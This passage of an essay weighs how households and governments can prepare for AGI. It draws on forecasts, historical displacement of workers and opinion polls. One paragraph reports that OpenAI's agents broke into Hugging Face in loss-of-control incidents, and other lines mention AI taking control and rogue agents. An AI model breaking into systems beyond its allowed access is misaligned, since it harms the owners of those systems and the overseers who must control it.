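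The size of that allowance is a guess, though. If experiments are a true bottleneck, a thousand or even a million times more thinking would add little. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average, so rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow ones in medicine. That may be right, but a century's worth of progress mostly in mathematics would change daily life less than the century that brought penicillin and tractors.

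If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about the pace, people will struggle to keep up. They compare a tenfold acceleration to everyone being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In that time people would have to deal with what they call *grand challenges*, developments whose handling greatly affects the value of present and future lives. Their list includes AI systems taking control, new weapons such as engineered pathogens, a small group using AI to seize power, and the question of what rights digital minds should have. A household can do very little about most of these. Another challenge, a fall in the share of income that goes to workers, would affect households more directly.

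MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons not to leave all of this to future AI. The argument for waiting is that if superintelligence turns out hostile, nothing else will matter, and if it turns out helpful, people can ask it to solve the remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some work, such as searching for new drugs by hand, which has limited value if AI will soon do it far better.

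Some problems arise before superintelligence is available to help solve them. For example, a group could use moderately capable AI to take over a country, and that group might then control any later superintelligence.

Other opportunities will be lost if people wait until superintelligence arrives. Treaties take years to negotiate, and the people in office when it arrives may have taken office years earlier. Two countries racing to build superintelligence might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the gains to a 20% chance of all of them. Both could therefore sign an agreement to share the gains before either wins, but the winner would have no reason to sign one afterward.

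A country could probably agree on how to share income from AGI more easily before it arrives than after. In 2026 few people can be sure whether AGI will make them richer or poorer, so a rule for sharing the gains would insure them against losing out. After AGI arrives, the people it has made richer will know who they are and may oppose the rule.

These are good reasons to start early, but the work usually doesn't fall to ordinary people. MacAskill and Moorhouse direct most of their proposals at governments, AI companies and researchers. They suggest that the public can vote for responsible candidates, choose which companies to buy from and draw attention to good investigative reporting. Otherwise the public depends on institutions to prepare on its behalf.

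### Why Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also favour preparing, but expect change to be much slower. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. Both were transformative, but reached their full effect only after people and organisations changed. They think this delay gives society time to build resilience.

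They have kept the framework while revising parts of it. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless there is a break with the past, for example if AI begins to improve itself. He doesn't expect any single laboratory achievement to put everyone out of work suddenly, but he does expect jobs to change radically.

Narayanan also warned against preparing for the wrong future. Someone who expects AI to replace human skills may try to get rich quickly and neglect learning. If AI instead makes skilled people more productive, that person will have wasted perhaps the best years in history for learning. A person could also make the opposite mistake and spend years and savings on a skill that machines then provide for almost nothing. Saving money while still doing some training hedges against both mistakes.

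Two months later, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are developing and testing models, relied too much on companies to take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. But they think the incidents support their view that warning signs appear gradually, because the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm.

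Their errors support the argument from ignorance, since two careful specialists misjudged an important development within a year and a half. Yet their main recommendation survived the mistake, as one would hope of a robust measure. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and say it must become central.

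*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique of the original essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and objects that gradual effects would not show that AI resembles earlier technologies. The objection seems fair, because electricity could not improve itself, so its slow spread is limited evidence about a technology that might. Kapoor and colleagues are testing whether AI agents can carry out open-ended research. Expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced in the first round, and the group plans to repeat the tests with better models.

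They want institutions to remove bottlenecks, for instance by making drug testing faster, so that people get the benefits of AI sooner. But these bottlenecks also give people time to adapt. If reform succeeded across the economy, the slow change their optimism depends on would speed up.

The speed of change affects what kind of preparation works. If change is slow, a government can try a measure and adjust it, but if change is fast, it needs rules that are already in place. One such rule is an automatic trigger, which starts or enlarges a benefit when a published statistic crosses a set level. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose agreeing beforehand on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. An automatic benefit costs little if the slow forecast is correct, because it may never start.

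### When it pays to prepare for something unlikely

Much depends on the cost of waiting, as an example with invented numbers shows. A state is considering a $20 million computer system that would take two years to build and would let its unemployment office handle five times the usual number of claims. Over the next ten years, there is a 5% chance of mass job losses from AGI, a 30% chance of an ordinary recession and a 65% chance of neither.

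Having the system ready saves the state's residents $300 million in evictions, debts and other harm from late payments if AGI causes mass job losses, and $100 million in a recession. If the state waited until claims began to rise before spending the money, the system would arrive two years late and prevent only 30% of the harm it could have prevented.

| Choice | Net gain if AGI causes mass job losses (5%) | Net gain in a recession (30%) | Net gain otherwise (65%) | Expected net gain |
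| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build now | $280 million | $80 million | −$20 million | $25 million |
| Wait for claims to rise | $70 million | $10 million | $0 | $6.5 million |

Building now is much better than waiting, even though AGI is unlikely to cause mass job losses within the decade. The state should build even if the chance of those losses is zero, because the 30% chance of a recession alone gives an expected benefit of $30 million. That is $10 million more than the cost, while waiting would gain only $3 million.

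A system useful only for AGI would have an expected benefit of 5% of $300 million, or $15 million, which is less than it costs. The chance of AGI causing mass job losses would have to exceed about 6.7% for the benefit to cover the cost. Waiting would also be the better choice if a system begun after claims rose could still prevent all the harm. In that case, waiting would gain $38 million on average, because the state would never pay for a system it didn't need.

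The example largely rebuts the argument from ignorance, since the state can make the right choice without a good forecast of AGI. It only partly rebuts the argument from irrelevance. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI kills everyone before the system is ever used. The expected benefit of building now halves to $22.5 million, which still covers the cost, but the net gain of $2.5 million is slightly less than the $3.25 million from waiting. At a 10% risk, the net gain is $20.5 million from building now and $5.85 million from waiting.

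The calculation doesn't rebut the argument from substitution, because it takes the chance of AGI as given. Suppose mass job losses would do $1 billion of harm without the system and $700 million with it. If having the system made politicians complacent enough to let the chance of those losses rise from 5% to 9%, the extra expected harm would be $28 million, more than the $25 million gain. The calculation can't show whether politicians would react this way.

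### Slowing AI to gain time

In the argument from substitution, slowing development is the alternative to preparation that needs protecting, but it can also be a form of preparation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up, and that people "must make wise use of the time we gain". According to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, leaders of some other large AI companies joined the call. Irving wants to go further and pause development now.

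Extra time would help the public mainly because institutions are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes all day to say hello. Four more years could be enough to pass a new benefit and get an agency ready to pay it.

In the example of the unemployment office, suppose a slowdown gave the state two years' notice of mass job losses from AGI. If those losses came, waiting would gain $280 million instead of $70 million, which raises its expected net gain from $6.5 million to $17 million. Building now would still be better, because recessions would come with no more notice than before. A slowdown therefore helps most in the places that have prepared least, but only if they use the time to prepare.

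There are several ways to slow down, and they can conflict. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a leading country could build a large enough lead to proceed cautiously during the fastest period of change. Governments could also require safety tests before companies release new models, though they would probably need an international agreement to keep less careful countries from pulling ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest speeding up some AI research now, so that an intelligence explosion begins earlier but has less room to accelerate. Amodei proposes the opposite. Speeding up seems riskier for the public, since it gives up time that people certainly have for a slower explosion that may not happen.

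Delay can also do harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and if AI speeds up medicine, a slowdown will mean more deaths like that. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

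Existing AI models would also stay in use during a slowdown. Employers could keep giving them new tasks for years, so some people would lose their jobs even if no laboratory ever trained a better model.

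## How people and institutions adapted to earlier technological change

Employers have been replacing workers with machines for more than two centuries, and economists have traced what happened to many of those workers. In the best-documented cases, the economy recovered better than the people who lost their jobs. New jobs went mainly to young people and newcomers, and many of the original workers ended up with lower pay or none.

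If the new work goes mostly to the next generation, a displaced worker of 50 needs help that lasts much longer than a few months, and a 15-year-old needs a different kind of help.

The evidence here comes from British industrialisation, the electrification of American factories, the dial telephone, the spread of American high schools, and competition from Chinese imports. The import competition was a trade shock rather than a technological change, but it provides some of the best evidence on how people adjust when their industry shrinks.

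### Sixty years in which wages lagged

Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46%, while the average real wage (what a wage could buy) rose by only 12%. Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, names the period after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in 1845 of working people "who own nothing and consume today what they earned yesterday". Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

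| Period | Yearly growth of output per worker | Yearly growth of the real wage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Someone who started work at 15 in 1800 would have been 45 in 1830, when the average wage bought no more than it had in 1800.

Allen explains the delay with a model in which people save only out of income from property. Inventions such as mechanical spinning and the steam engine raised the demand for capital, which included houses and city streets as well as mills. Capital was scarce, so its yearly return rose from about 10% in the late 18th century to over 20% by the middle of the 19th. Profits grew from about 20% of national income to over 40%, and labour's share fell from about 60% to about half. The owners invested part of their profits, and eventually there was enough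 capital for wages to rise along with productivity. Population growth prolonged the delay because each additional worker needed equipment and housing. When Allen ran the model without population growth, the delay disappeared.

The economic historian Gregory Clark disputes the wage figures. He built a different index of consumer prices and concluded that workers gained more from industrialisation than owners did. Allen replies that some of Clark's price series are better than the older ones and some are worse, and that an index using the best of each comes out close to the older one. Even Clark's figures show a pause, though a milder one.

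Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, agrees that output per worker grew faster than what wages could buy, but finds that labour's share of income changed little. Both can be true if the goods workers made became cheaper relative to the goods they bought. Suppose a weaver makes four yards of cloth a day and is paid two of them. A better loom raises output to eight yards and the weaver's pay to four, which is still half. But if the price of cloth has halved relative to bread, four yards buy only as much bread as two did before.

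If Allen is right, workers would have done much better with a stake in the mills, but if Crafts is right, cheaper food might have done more for them. Parliament kept food expensive until 1846 through the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports. Allen also considers these laws but treats them as secondary because his model reproduces the pause without them. On either account, wage earners waited decades to benefit much from growth.

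### Why electric factories took forty years

Electricity was slow to raise output in American factories. Electric motors first drove factory machinery in the early 1880s, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, yet by 1900 they supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Devine (1983) puts their share at about 78% in 1929, 45 years after their first use in a factory.

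A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft, and belts carried the power from the shaft to the machines. Many owners who bought electric motors kept most of this arrangement and used each motor to turn a section of shaft for a group of machines. The large gains came later, from giving every machine its own motor. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that factories could then be single-storey buildings with lighter walls, since no heavy shafts hung overhead. Managers could also place machines in the order the work needed and alter one department without stopping the whole plant.

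To get all these benefits, an owner usually had to build a new factory, and it didn't pay to abandon an old one that still worked. Power from central stations also didn't become much cheaper until around the First World War. For about three decades, manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

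Factory workers' hourly wages, relative to prices in general, were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. But David and Wright connect the rise mainly with the end of mass immigration from Europe, which had brought in more than a million people a year before 1914. Labour had become scarce for reasons that had little to do with electricity, so the 1920s are weak evidence that a productivity boom alone raises wages.

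David's *Computer and Dynamo* uses this history to explain why computers also brought disappointing productivity gains at first. The same history supports Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI will take decades to have its full effect. But the slow start was a poor guide to the later pace. David and Wright report that electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80% in the ten years after 1919. A government looking at factories in 1900 could easily have concluded that electric motors didn't matter much.

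### The operators and the women who came after them

National averages don't show what happened to the people who lost work. The automation of American telephone exchanges is an unusually good case for studying them, because one machine replaced one occupation on a known date in each city.

In 1920, American telephone operators, most of them young women, connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T, the main telephone company, was the country's largest employer, with over 1% of American workers outside farming. Over the next two decades it installed mechanical switches in more than half of the network, which let customers dial their own calls.

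*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compared about 2,800 smaller cities, 261 of which had switched to dialling by 1940. Similar places often switched at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, another mill town ten miles away, in 1939. Because women's surnames usually changed when they married, Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees on a genealogy website to link each woman's census records. In both the cities that switched and those that didn't, they compared operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods.

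When a city switched, the number of young women working there as operators fell at once by 50% to 80%. Women who had been operators before the switch were about 8 percentage points less likely to be operators at the next ten-yearly census than they would otherwise have been. The figure is fairly small because most operators left the job within a few years anyway. Those over 25, who were the most likely to have stayed, lost the most and were about 7 points less likely to have any paid work. Former operators of all ages who were still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

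A government survey from the time, which Feigenbaum and Gross cite, gives some idea of the first year. Of 78 operators who had lost their jobs in two cities, the telephone company had taken back 18 and other employers had hired 33. Many of the women had been unemployed between jobs and were now earning less.

The girls who reached working age after the switch did much better. Feigenbaum and Gross found that the percentage of young women with jobs barely changed. More of them took typing and secretarial jobs, which paid about as well as operating a switchboard, and more, especially the youngest, took restaurant jobs, which paid less. Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that employers found new uses for workers who had become available.

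Operators had held only about 2% of young women's jobs, so the employment estimate is too imprecise to firmly rule out that none of those jobs were replaced. The growth of typing and restaurant work makes that unlikely. However, new jobs didn't make up for the old ones in cities that depended heavily on manufacturing, or during the Great Depression. A young woman who left school in Lowell in 1939 had fewer offices to apply to than one in a city with many banks and insurers.

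### Towns that recovered without their original workers

Much the same thing happened in American manufacturing towns seventy years later, though the cause was foreign competition rather than machines. After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, its cheaper furniture, clothing, electronics and toys took sales from American factories, and the factories closed. Someone who had made furniture for 20 years was left in much the same position as a worker replaced by a machine.

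*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) uses employers' records linked to the census to follow both towns and individual workers from 2000 to 2019. It measures each local labour market's exposure to Chinese competition by what its factories made and how fast American imports of those goods from China grew. Those imports could also have grown because American firms were failing for other reasons, so the paper uses China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate China's part in the growth.

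Compared with areas less exposed to Chinese competition, an area one standard deviation more exposed than average (a substantial but not extreme difference) had lost manufacturing jobs equal to 1.4% of its original working-age population by 2019, or about one manufacturing job in seven. Other jobs grew by 3.5%, so the area had more jobs than it would have had without Chinese competition, but all of the net gain came after 2010. Because the population had grown faster than employment, the percentage of working-age people with a job was still about one percentage point lower in 2019, though that estimate is imprecise.

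The new jobs were mostly in clinics, schools, shops and restaurants, which tend to pay less than manufacturing. They went largely to young adults who had been children in 2000 and to immigrants starting their first American jobs. Few went to former factory workers. Manufacturing employment shrank mainly because young men without degrees, who would once have gone into the factories, no longer did.

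Autor and colleagues also followed people who worked in manufacturing in 2000. In the more exposed areas, these workers' employment rate was about one percentage point lower by 2010. The rate had mostly caught up by 2019, but fewer of them had reached well-paid jobs, and those who had started on low pay did worst. Autor and colleagues write in their summary that these workers did not fully recover their lost earnings and tended to "age in place".

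The factory workers became less likely to take a job elsewhere, although economists' standard models predicted that people would leave places with fewer good jobs, as some of the telephone operators had. Autor and colleagues suggest that falling house prices may have made staying more attractive, but they haven't tested this. Many economists also underestimated the problem, and for nearly two decades after Chinese exports took off in the early 1990s, they thought that American workers were coping well.

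A town's job figures can be misleading about how its residents are doing. A government that had judged its help for these towns in 2019 by counting jobs might have declared success, even though most of the people it set out to help had never benefited. Any measure of how displaced workers are doing has to track the workers themselves.

### How Americans built high schools

Young people can adapt more easily partly because they have less to lose. When telephone switchboards were automated, a 16-year-old girl had not already spent years working as an operator. But she needed to know how to spell to become a typist, and in the early 20th century a growing number of American teenagers had spent several more years at school than their parents.

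The share of American youths who finished high school rose from 9% in 1910 to 40% in 1935, and in the Pacific states it rose from about 10% to 60%, according to Goldin and Katz (1999) in *Human Capital and Social Capital*. *Mass Secondary Schooling and the State*, also by Goldin and Katz, reports that national enrolment in secondary school rose from 18% to 71% between 1910 and 1940. No other country expanded secondary schooling nearly so early. By the mid-1950s the United States was 35 years ahead of Britain in the schooling of 14- to 17-year-olds, according to *Why the United States Led in Education*.

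Local taxpayers paid for most schooling. In 1925 the states and the federal government together supplied only 16% of school spending, and about 130,000 school districts supplied the rest. This was a large commitment, because four years of high school cost as much per pupil as the eight years before them.

The obvious reason to pay for high schools was that they raised earnings. Using a 1915 census from Iowa, one of the few early records of both schooling and pay, Goldin and Katz estimate that each year of high school added about 12% to a person's earnings. Parents could see the benefit, but many taxpayers had no children at school. To persuade them, Iowa's school officials told landlords that a farm would sell better with free transport to a good school, and told childless people that in old age they would have to rely on people who were now pupils.

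Such arguments worked best in small, close-knit towns whose residents had similar incomes and backgrounds, and less well where factories offered teenagers jobs. High schools also spread slowly in the South. Goldin and Katz conclude that the movement came from the grassroots, although states also passed stricter school attendance laws in these years. Many small districts helped, because a town could build a high school without first persuading a majority of the state.

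American schools taught general subjects, while several European countries relied more on apprenticeships. In Education Next's *The Human Capital Century*, Goldin argues that general schooling suits a country where technology changes quickly and people move around, because it lets them change occupations. She acknowledges that an academic education may leave some pupils behind.

High school was a form of preparation that still worked when most people completed it. The return to a year of high school had fallen by almost half by 1955, so part of the early graduates' advantage had come from being scarce. But a substantial return remained when most young people had a diploma, and the gap between high and low wages narrowed. If schooling had only helped graduates get ahead of other people, the return would have nearly vanished.

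The high schools that districts were building were also meant for teenagers, so a 45-year-old clerk in 1915 paid taxes for them but got little from them. Even this unusually quick reform took 30 years to raise the graduation rate from a tenth to a half, and those graduates then took decades to replace older workers.

### Help that arrived late

Income protection came even more slowly. Britain introduced compulsory unemployment insurance in 1911, more than 60 years after Engels' pause had ended, and only for certain trades. The United States followed with the Social Security Act of 1935. The operators in Lawrence had lost their jobs 11 years earlier, in 1924, and their only help came from telephone companies, which asked local businesses to hire them.

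Older forms of help didn't always fit the new conditions. Allen notes that England's poor relief paid men to stay in the countryside, which discouraged them from moving to the growing towns. Parliament made that relief harsher in 1834, while wages were still lagging.

High schools probably differed from unemployment insurance partly because a small community could provide them on its own. A few hundred Iowa households could agree to build a school and expect to gain through their children's pay or the price of their land. A single town can't easily insure its workers against the closure of its only factory, because they would all claim benefits just as tax revenue fell. Autor and colleagues cite earlier research showing that competition from Chinese imports cut local tax revenue and public services. Protection against that kind of loss has to come from a wider area, where agreement takes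 longer to reach.

Autor and colleagues suspect that Social Security pensions and Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, helped the manufacturing towns recover without any new laws. Neither programme was designed to deal with Chinese imports. As factory workers retired, federal money paid for their care, which created jobs for nurses and then for the teachers of the nurses' children. This is a conjecture, but it fits the timing and the kinds of jobs that grew.

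### How far the comparison with AGI holds

An occupation can shrink without layoffs if young people choose other work as older workers retire, but this takes time. For example, in an occupation with 1,000 workers whose ages are spread evenly over 40-year careers, 25 would retire each year. If employers needed half as many workers after 20 years, retirement alone would remove the other 500, and nobody would have to lose a job. If the same reduction took five years, only 125 would have retired and 375 would be out of work. New technology therefore harms existing workers less when it spreads over a generation, even if it eventually eliminates just as many jobs.

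AI could spread much faster than electric motors did. Its abilities are improving quickly, and an office can rent a model over the internet without putting up a new building. The office still has to rearrange its work, as the factories did, and that could take years. AI agents may shorten that time by helping to redesign the procedures.

Feigenbaum and Gross are more hopeful because telephone operators disappeared more abruptly than most occupations now at risk probably will, and local economies coped. They wrote this before AI agents could carry a job through many steps, but the argument still has some force, because if a city can absorb the sudden loss of one large occupation, speed alone need not be disastrous.

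The telephone operators' case is a limited guide to AGI because it involved only one occupation. Operators held about 2% of young women's jobs, and offices, shops and restaurants were still hiring. Even manufacturing as a whole provided only about 14% of American private-sector jobs when Chinese competition began. AGI could automate the typist's job in the same few years as the operator's. The telephone study's exceptions are discouraging, because displacement seemed to prevail where young women had few other jobs to turn to.

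The telephone study and the import study both compare places that were hit hard with places that were not. This comparison is a good way to show how much worse off one town was than another, but it can't show what happens when every town is hit at once. As the exposed towns recovered, they drew on the rest of the country for customers, federal pensions and new residents. If AGI reduced work everywhere, there would be less of all three.

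The comparison with artificial general intelligence is weakest on whether there will be new tasks for people to do. A telephone switch couldn't type a letter, so a would-be operator could make a living as a typist. In Allen's account of Britain, investment eventually raised wages because mills needed people to run them, so more mills meant more competition for workers. If machines could run the mills too, owners could keep investing without hiring anyone, and the process that ended Engels' pause would never start. Korinek and Suh argue that new occupations wouldn't help either if machines could do those too.

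History is therefore a fair guide to the transition, at least while AI leaves plenty of work that people do better or more cheaply. It gives little reason to expect the same recovery in a post-AGI economy. Young people leaving school have done most of the adapting in the past, so their job prospects might help tell the two apart. If they struggle to find decent work for several years even while the economy is growing, the usual way of recovering is probably failing.

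## What warnings and education change

In June 2026, 73% of Americans under 30 already thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% two years earlier, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

A warning about AGI helps people only if they hear it, believe it, and act on it in a way that leaves them better off. Nearly all Americans have heard something about AI, and most believe it will eliminate jobs. Far fewer have done anything about it, and some of what they have done may not help.

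### What Americans believed in 2026

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national Quinnipiac University poll released on September 30, reports that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. More people feared humans using AI to do harm (52%) than feared AI agents acting on their own (33%).

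The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults in the last week of September and found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In Pew's June survey of 3,488 adults, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and only 5% expected more jobs.

These answers count somewhat against the argument from substitution, that talk of adapting to AGI makes people stop resisting it. After years of such talk, 77% of Americans want companies to stop or slow down. The polls can't show whether the figure would have been higher without that talk.

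Quinnipiac's poll followed widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents, so some of the alarm may fade. Answers to Pew's broader question about AI in daily life suggest that the general mood changes slowly. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, even though AI improved greatly in between.

### Hearing about AI and believing the forecasts

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that by February 2026, 96% of American adults had heard at least a little about AI. The share who had heard a lot was 48%, up from 26% in 2022. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 70% call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI.

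That confidence may be misplaced. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, conducted in late 2024. When asked whether language models such as ChatGPT work by prediction, by following preset rules or by copying the human brain, only 24% chose prediction, the correct answer, compared with the roughly one third expected from random guessing.

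Belief in AGI was also limited, at least in Sweden. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, surveyed 1,026 Swedes between June and October 2024. Only 28.4% thought AI would ever do all types of jobs as well as humans. This is a stricter standard than AGI, because it includes physical work such as plumbing. But 33.9% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, which could presumably learn physical work too. Perhaps people answer each question separately rather than from a consistent picture of the future. Only a quarter of the people invited took part, so the percentages are rough.

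People also find it easier to believe that AI will take other people's jobs than their own. In March 2026, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but 30% feared that it would make their own job obsolete, according to GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026). *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026) reports a wider gap in a December 2025 survey of workers. About 60% expected layoffs or falling employment in their industry, while about 10% feared losing their own job to AI.

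These beliefs needn't conflict. If an industry is about to cut one job in ten, all its workers can correctly predict layoffs, and nine in ten can correctly expect to stay. But the workers who will lose their jobs probably feel as safe as the others, and they have the most reason to prepare.

### An experiment with three dates

Two political scientists, Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University, tested whether people ignore AGI because it sounds far away, in an experiment published in The Journal of Politics. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to threaten the jobs of a wide range of workers, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The date given was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for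 the third. The fourth group read no forecast.

Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, and rated their confidence in those estimates. They also reported how much they worried about losing work and whether they supported policies such as limits on automation, money for retraining and a universal basic income.

Forecasts with earlier dates generally did not make people more worried about job loss or more supportive of any of the three policies, according to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, those groups were more concerned about technological unemployment than the group that had read none, but their policy views were no different.

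The only date that significantly raised worry about job loss was 2060, the most distant one. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that Menon and Zhang suggest people may have found that date more believable. If so, warnings from forecasters who honestly expect AGI within a few years are easier to dismiss because the date is so near.

This is a single survey, and it tested a weak kind of warning. People read one short text once, which is very different from watching a colleague lose a job to an AI agent. The survey also took place before AI agents could do much office work. With roughly 610 people in each group, it could easily have missed a shift of three or four percentage points in support for a policy. It measured opinions, so it can't show whether anyone later saved money or wrote to a politician.

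But earlier experiments had similar results. After running three, Zhang wrote in the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) that raising awareness of automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers. Opposite changes can also cancel out in an average. When Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) gave Americans and Germans scientific information about automation's likely effects on work, people became less worried on average, but their demand for new policies moved in opposite directions depending on their prior beliefs.

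### Warnings about a person's own job

People who hear a forecast about the whole economy can still assume that they will be spared. Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, tested more personal information. They asked 4,284 American workers how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, because of automation within ten years. The average answer was 35%. They then showed some workers the average estimate that people in their own occupation had given in an earlier survey. A driver who had guessed 20%, for example, might learn that other drivers had guessed 60% on average.

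Seeing a figure at least 50 percentage points above their own guess led workers to want an average income tax rate 4 points higher and more than doubled the basic income they favoured. Bad news also made workers more likely to say they would join a union.

In one experiment, seeing figures about automation did not make workers more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation. Among workers who saw no figures, those who feared automation more were more likely to have such plans, but the experiment suggests that something other than fear explains much of this link. For example, people who are already unhappy in a job may both expect to lose it and want to leave it.

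Asking for protection instead of retraining could be sensible. A worker who learns that their job is at risk still doesn't know which other jobs will be safe, and can't find out by taking a course.

It is also unclear how long such effects last. *Do People Have Economic Expectations?* (Andre, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) found that people who had never formed an expectation about inflation reacted more strongly to an expert forecast than people who had, but that more of the effect on them wore off within two or three days. In a separate experiment on the stock market, people without an earlier expectation also based their investment choices less on the return they said they expected. Many people have probably never thought about when AGI will arrive. If they respond in the same way, an alarming news report could greatly change their answers to a poll the next day but have very little effect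 on what they do.

### From opinion to action

Battiston and colleagues measured the gap between opinion and action in a survey. Among people who had read no political message, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The researchers also offered everyone in the survey a choice of three Change.org petitions, one optimistic about the technology, one pessimistic and one balanced. Almost 43% said they would sign one. At the end of the survey they could click through to the website and sign, and about 3% did.

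Some people who intended to sign a petition must have given up because it meant visiting another website. But signing a petition is one of the easiest political acts, and fewer than one in ten of them did it. Political messages did not help much either. A statement warning of job losses raised demand for government action by 6.7 percentage points, a larger shift than Menon and Zhang's forecasts produced, but optimistic and balanced statements lowered willingness to sign any petition by about 3 points. Battiston and colleagues think this may help explain why politicians have been reluctant to campaign on AI.

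Still, 3% of the American population would be 6.8 million signatures, according to Battiston and colleagues, and a movement of that size could get a law passed. If one voter in thirty campaigns successfully for better unemployment benefits, everyone who qualifies gets them, whereas an emergency fund protects only the household that builds it.

The public already supports such measures. Karger and Kuusela (2026) found that experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining, while the public supported those as well as a job guarantee and universal basic income. But voters who want the government to protect workers from AI may not know which candidate to choose, because the public doesn't clearly trust either party more on the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could do a good job.

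Among households, worry doesn't seem to lead to saving. Chapleau and colleagues found that workers who feared losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their income in the coming year, after accounting for differences in income, age and other characteristics. People building up a reserve would expect to save more, but many of these workers may have had little to spare. In 2025, 35% of workers who could afford less than the year before expected their saving rate to fall, compared with 11% of those whose purchasing power had held up. Families that are behind on their rent need money more than a better forecast of AGI.

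Truck drivers are a rare example of people changing what they do. *Essays in Household Finance* (2026), a University of Washington doctoral thesis, reports that the numbers of new commercial driving licences and truck drivers fell disproportionately in areas more exposed to self-driving vehicles. Drivers who stayed worked longer hours and took out fewer mortgages than less exposed drivers nearby.

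So people respond to automation before it arrives, at least when it threatens one recognisable job. Working more while the work lasts and avoiding a large debt both seem reasonable. Staying out of trucking was wise if self-driving trucks take over soon, but if that takes 20 years, some of the people who chose another trade will have missed out on decent pay in the meantime.

### Why storm warnings work better

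People who hear a hurricane warning seldom leave at once. Most check first, by ringing a relative or seeing whether the neighbours are packing. Sociologists who study disasters call this milling. They have found that people are more likely to leave if the warning names the places in danger and gives exact instructions with a deadline. People are also more likely to leave if they trust whoever issued the warning and believe that leaving will make them safer.

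By contrast, the message that AGI may arrive by 2030 and transform the economy includes no location or instructions. Many of the best-known warnings come from the heads of AI companies, whom 74% of Americans trust little or not at all, according to Quinnipiac's September poll. People also can't see whether their neighbours are preparing by saving money, whereas they would notice them packing to leave.

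The hardest condition to meet is that people believe acting will help. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night, and feared for his own job. But he added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it", according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). He already believes the warning, so another forecast would not help him much.

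A more useful warning would be narrower. If a call centre plans to halve its staff by June, its workers could be given a date, a named contact at the job centre, and a list of the benefits they qualify for and the papers they need to claim them. Only the employer knows about the plan early enough to provide this, so useful warnings depend on employers sharing information as well as on expert forecasts.

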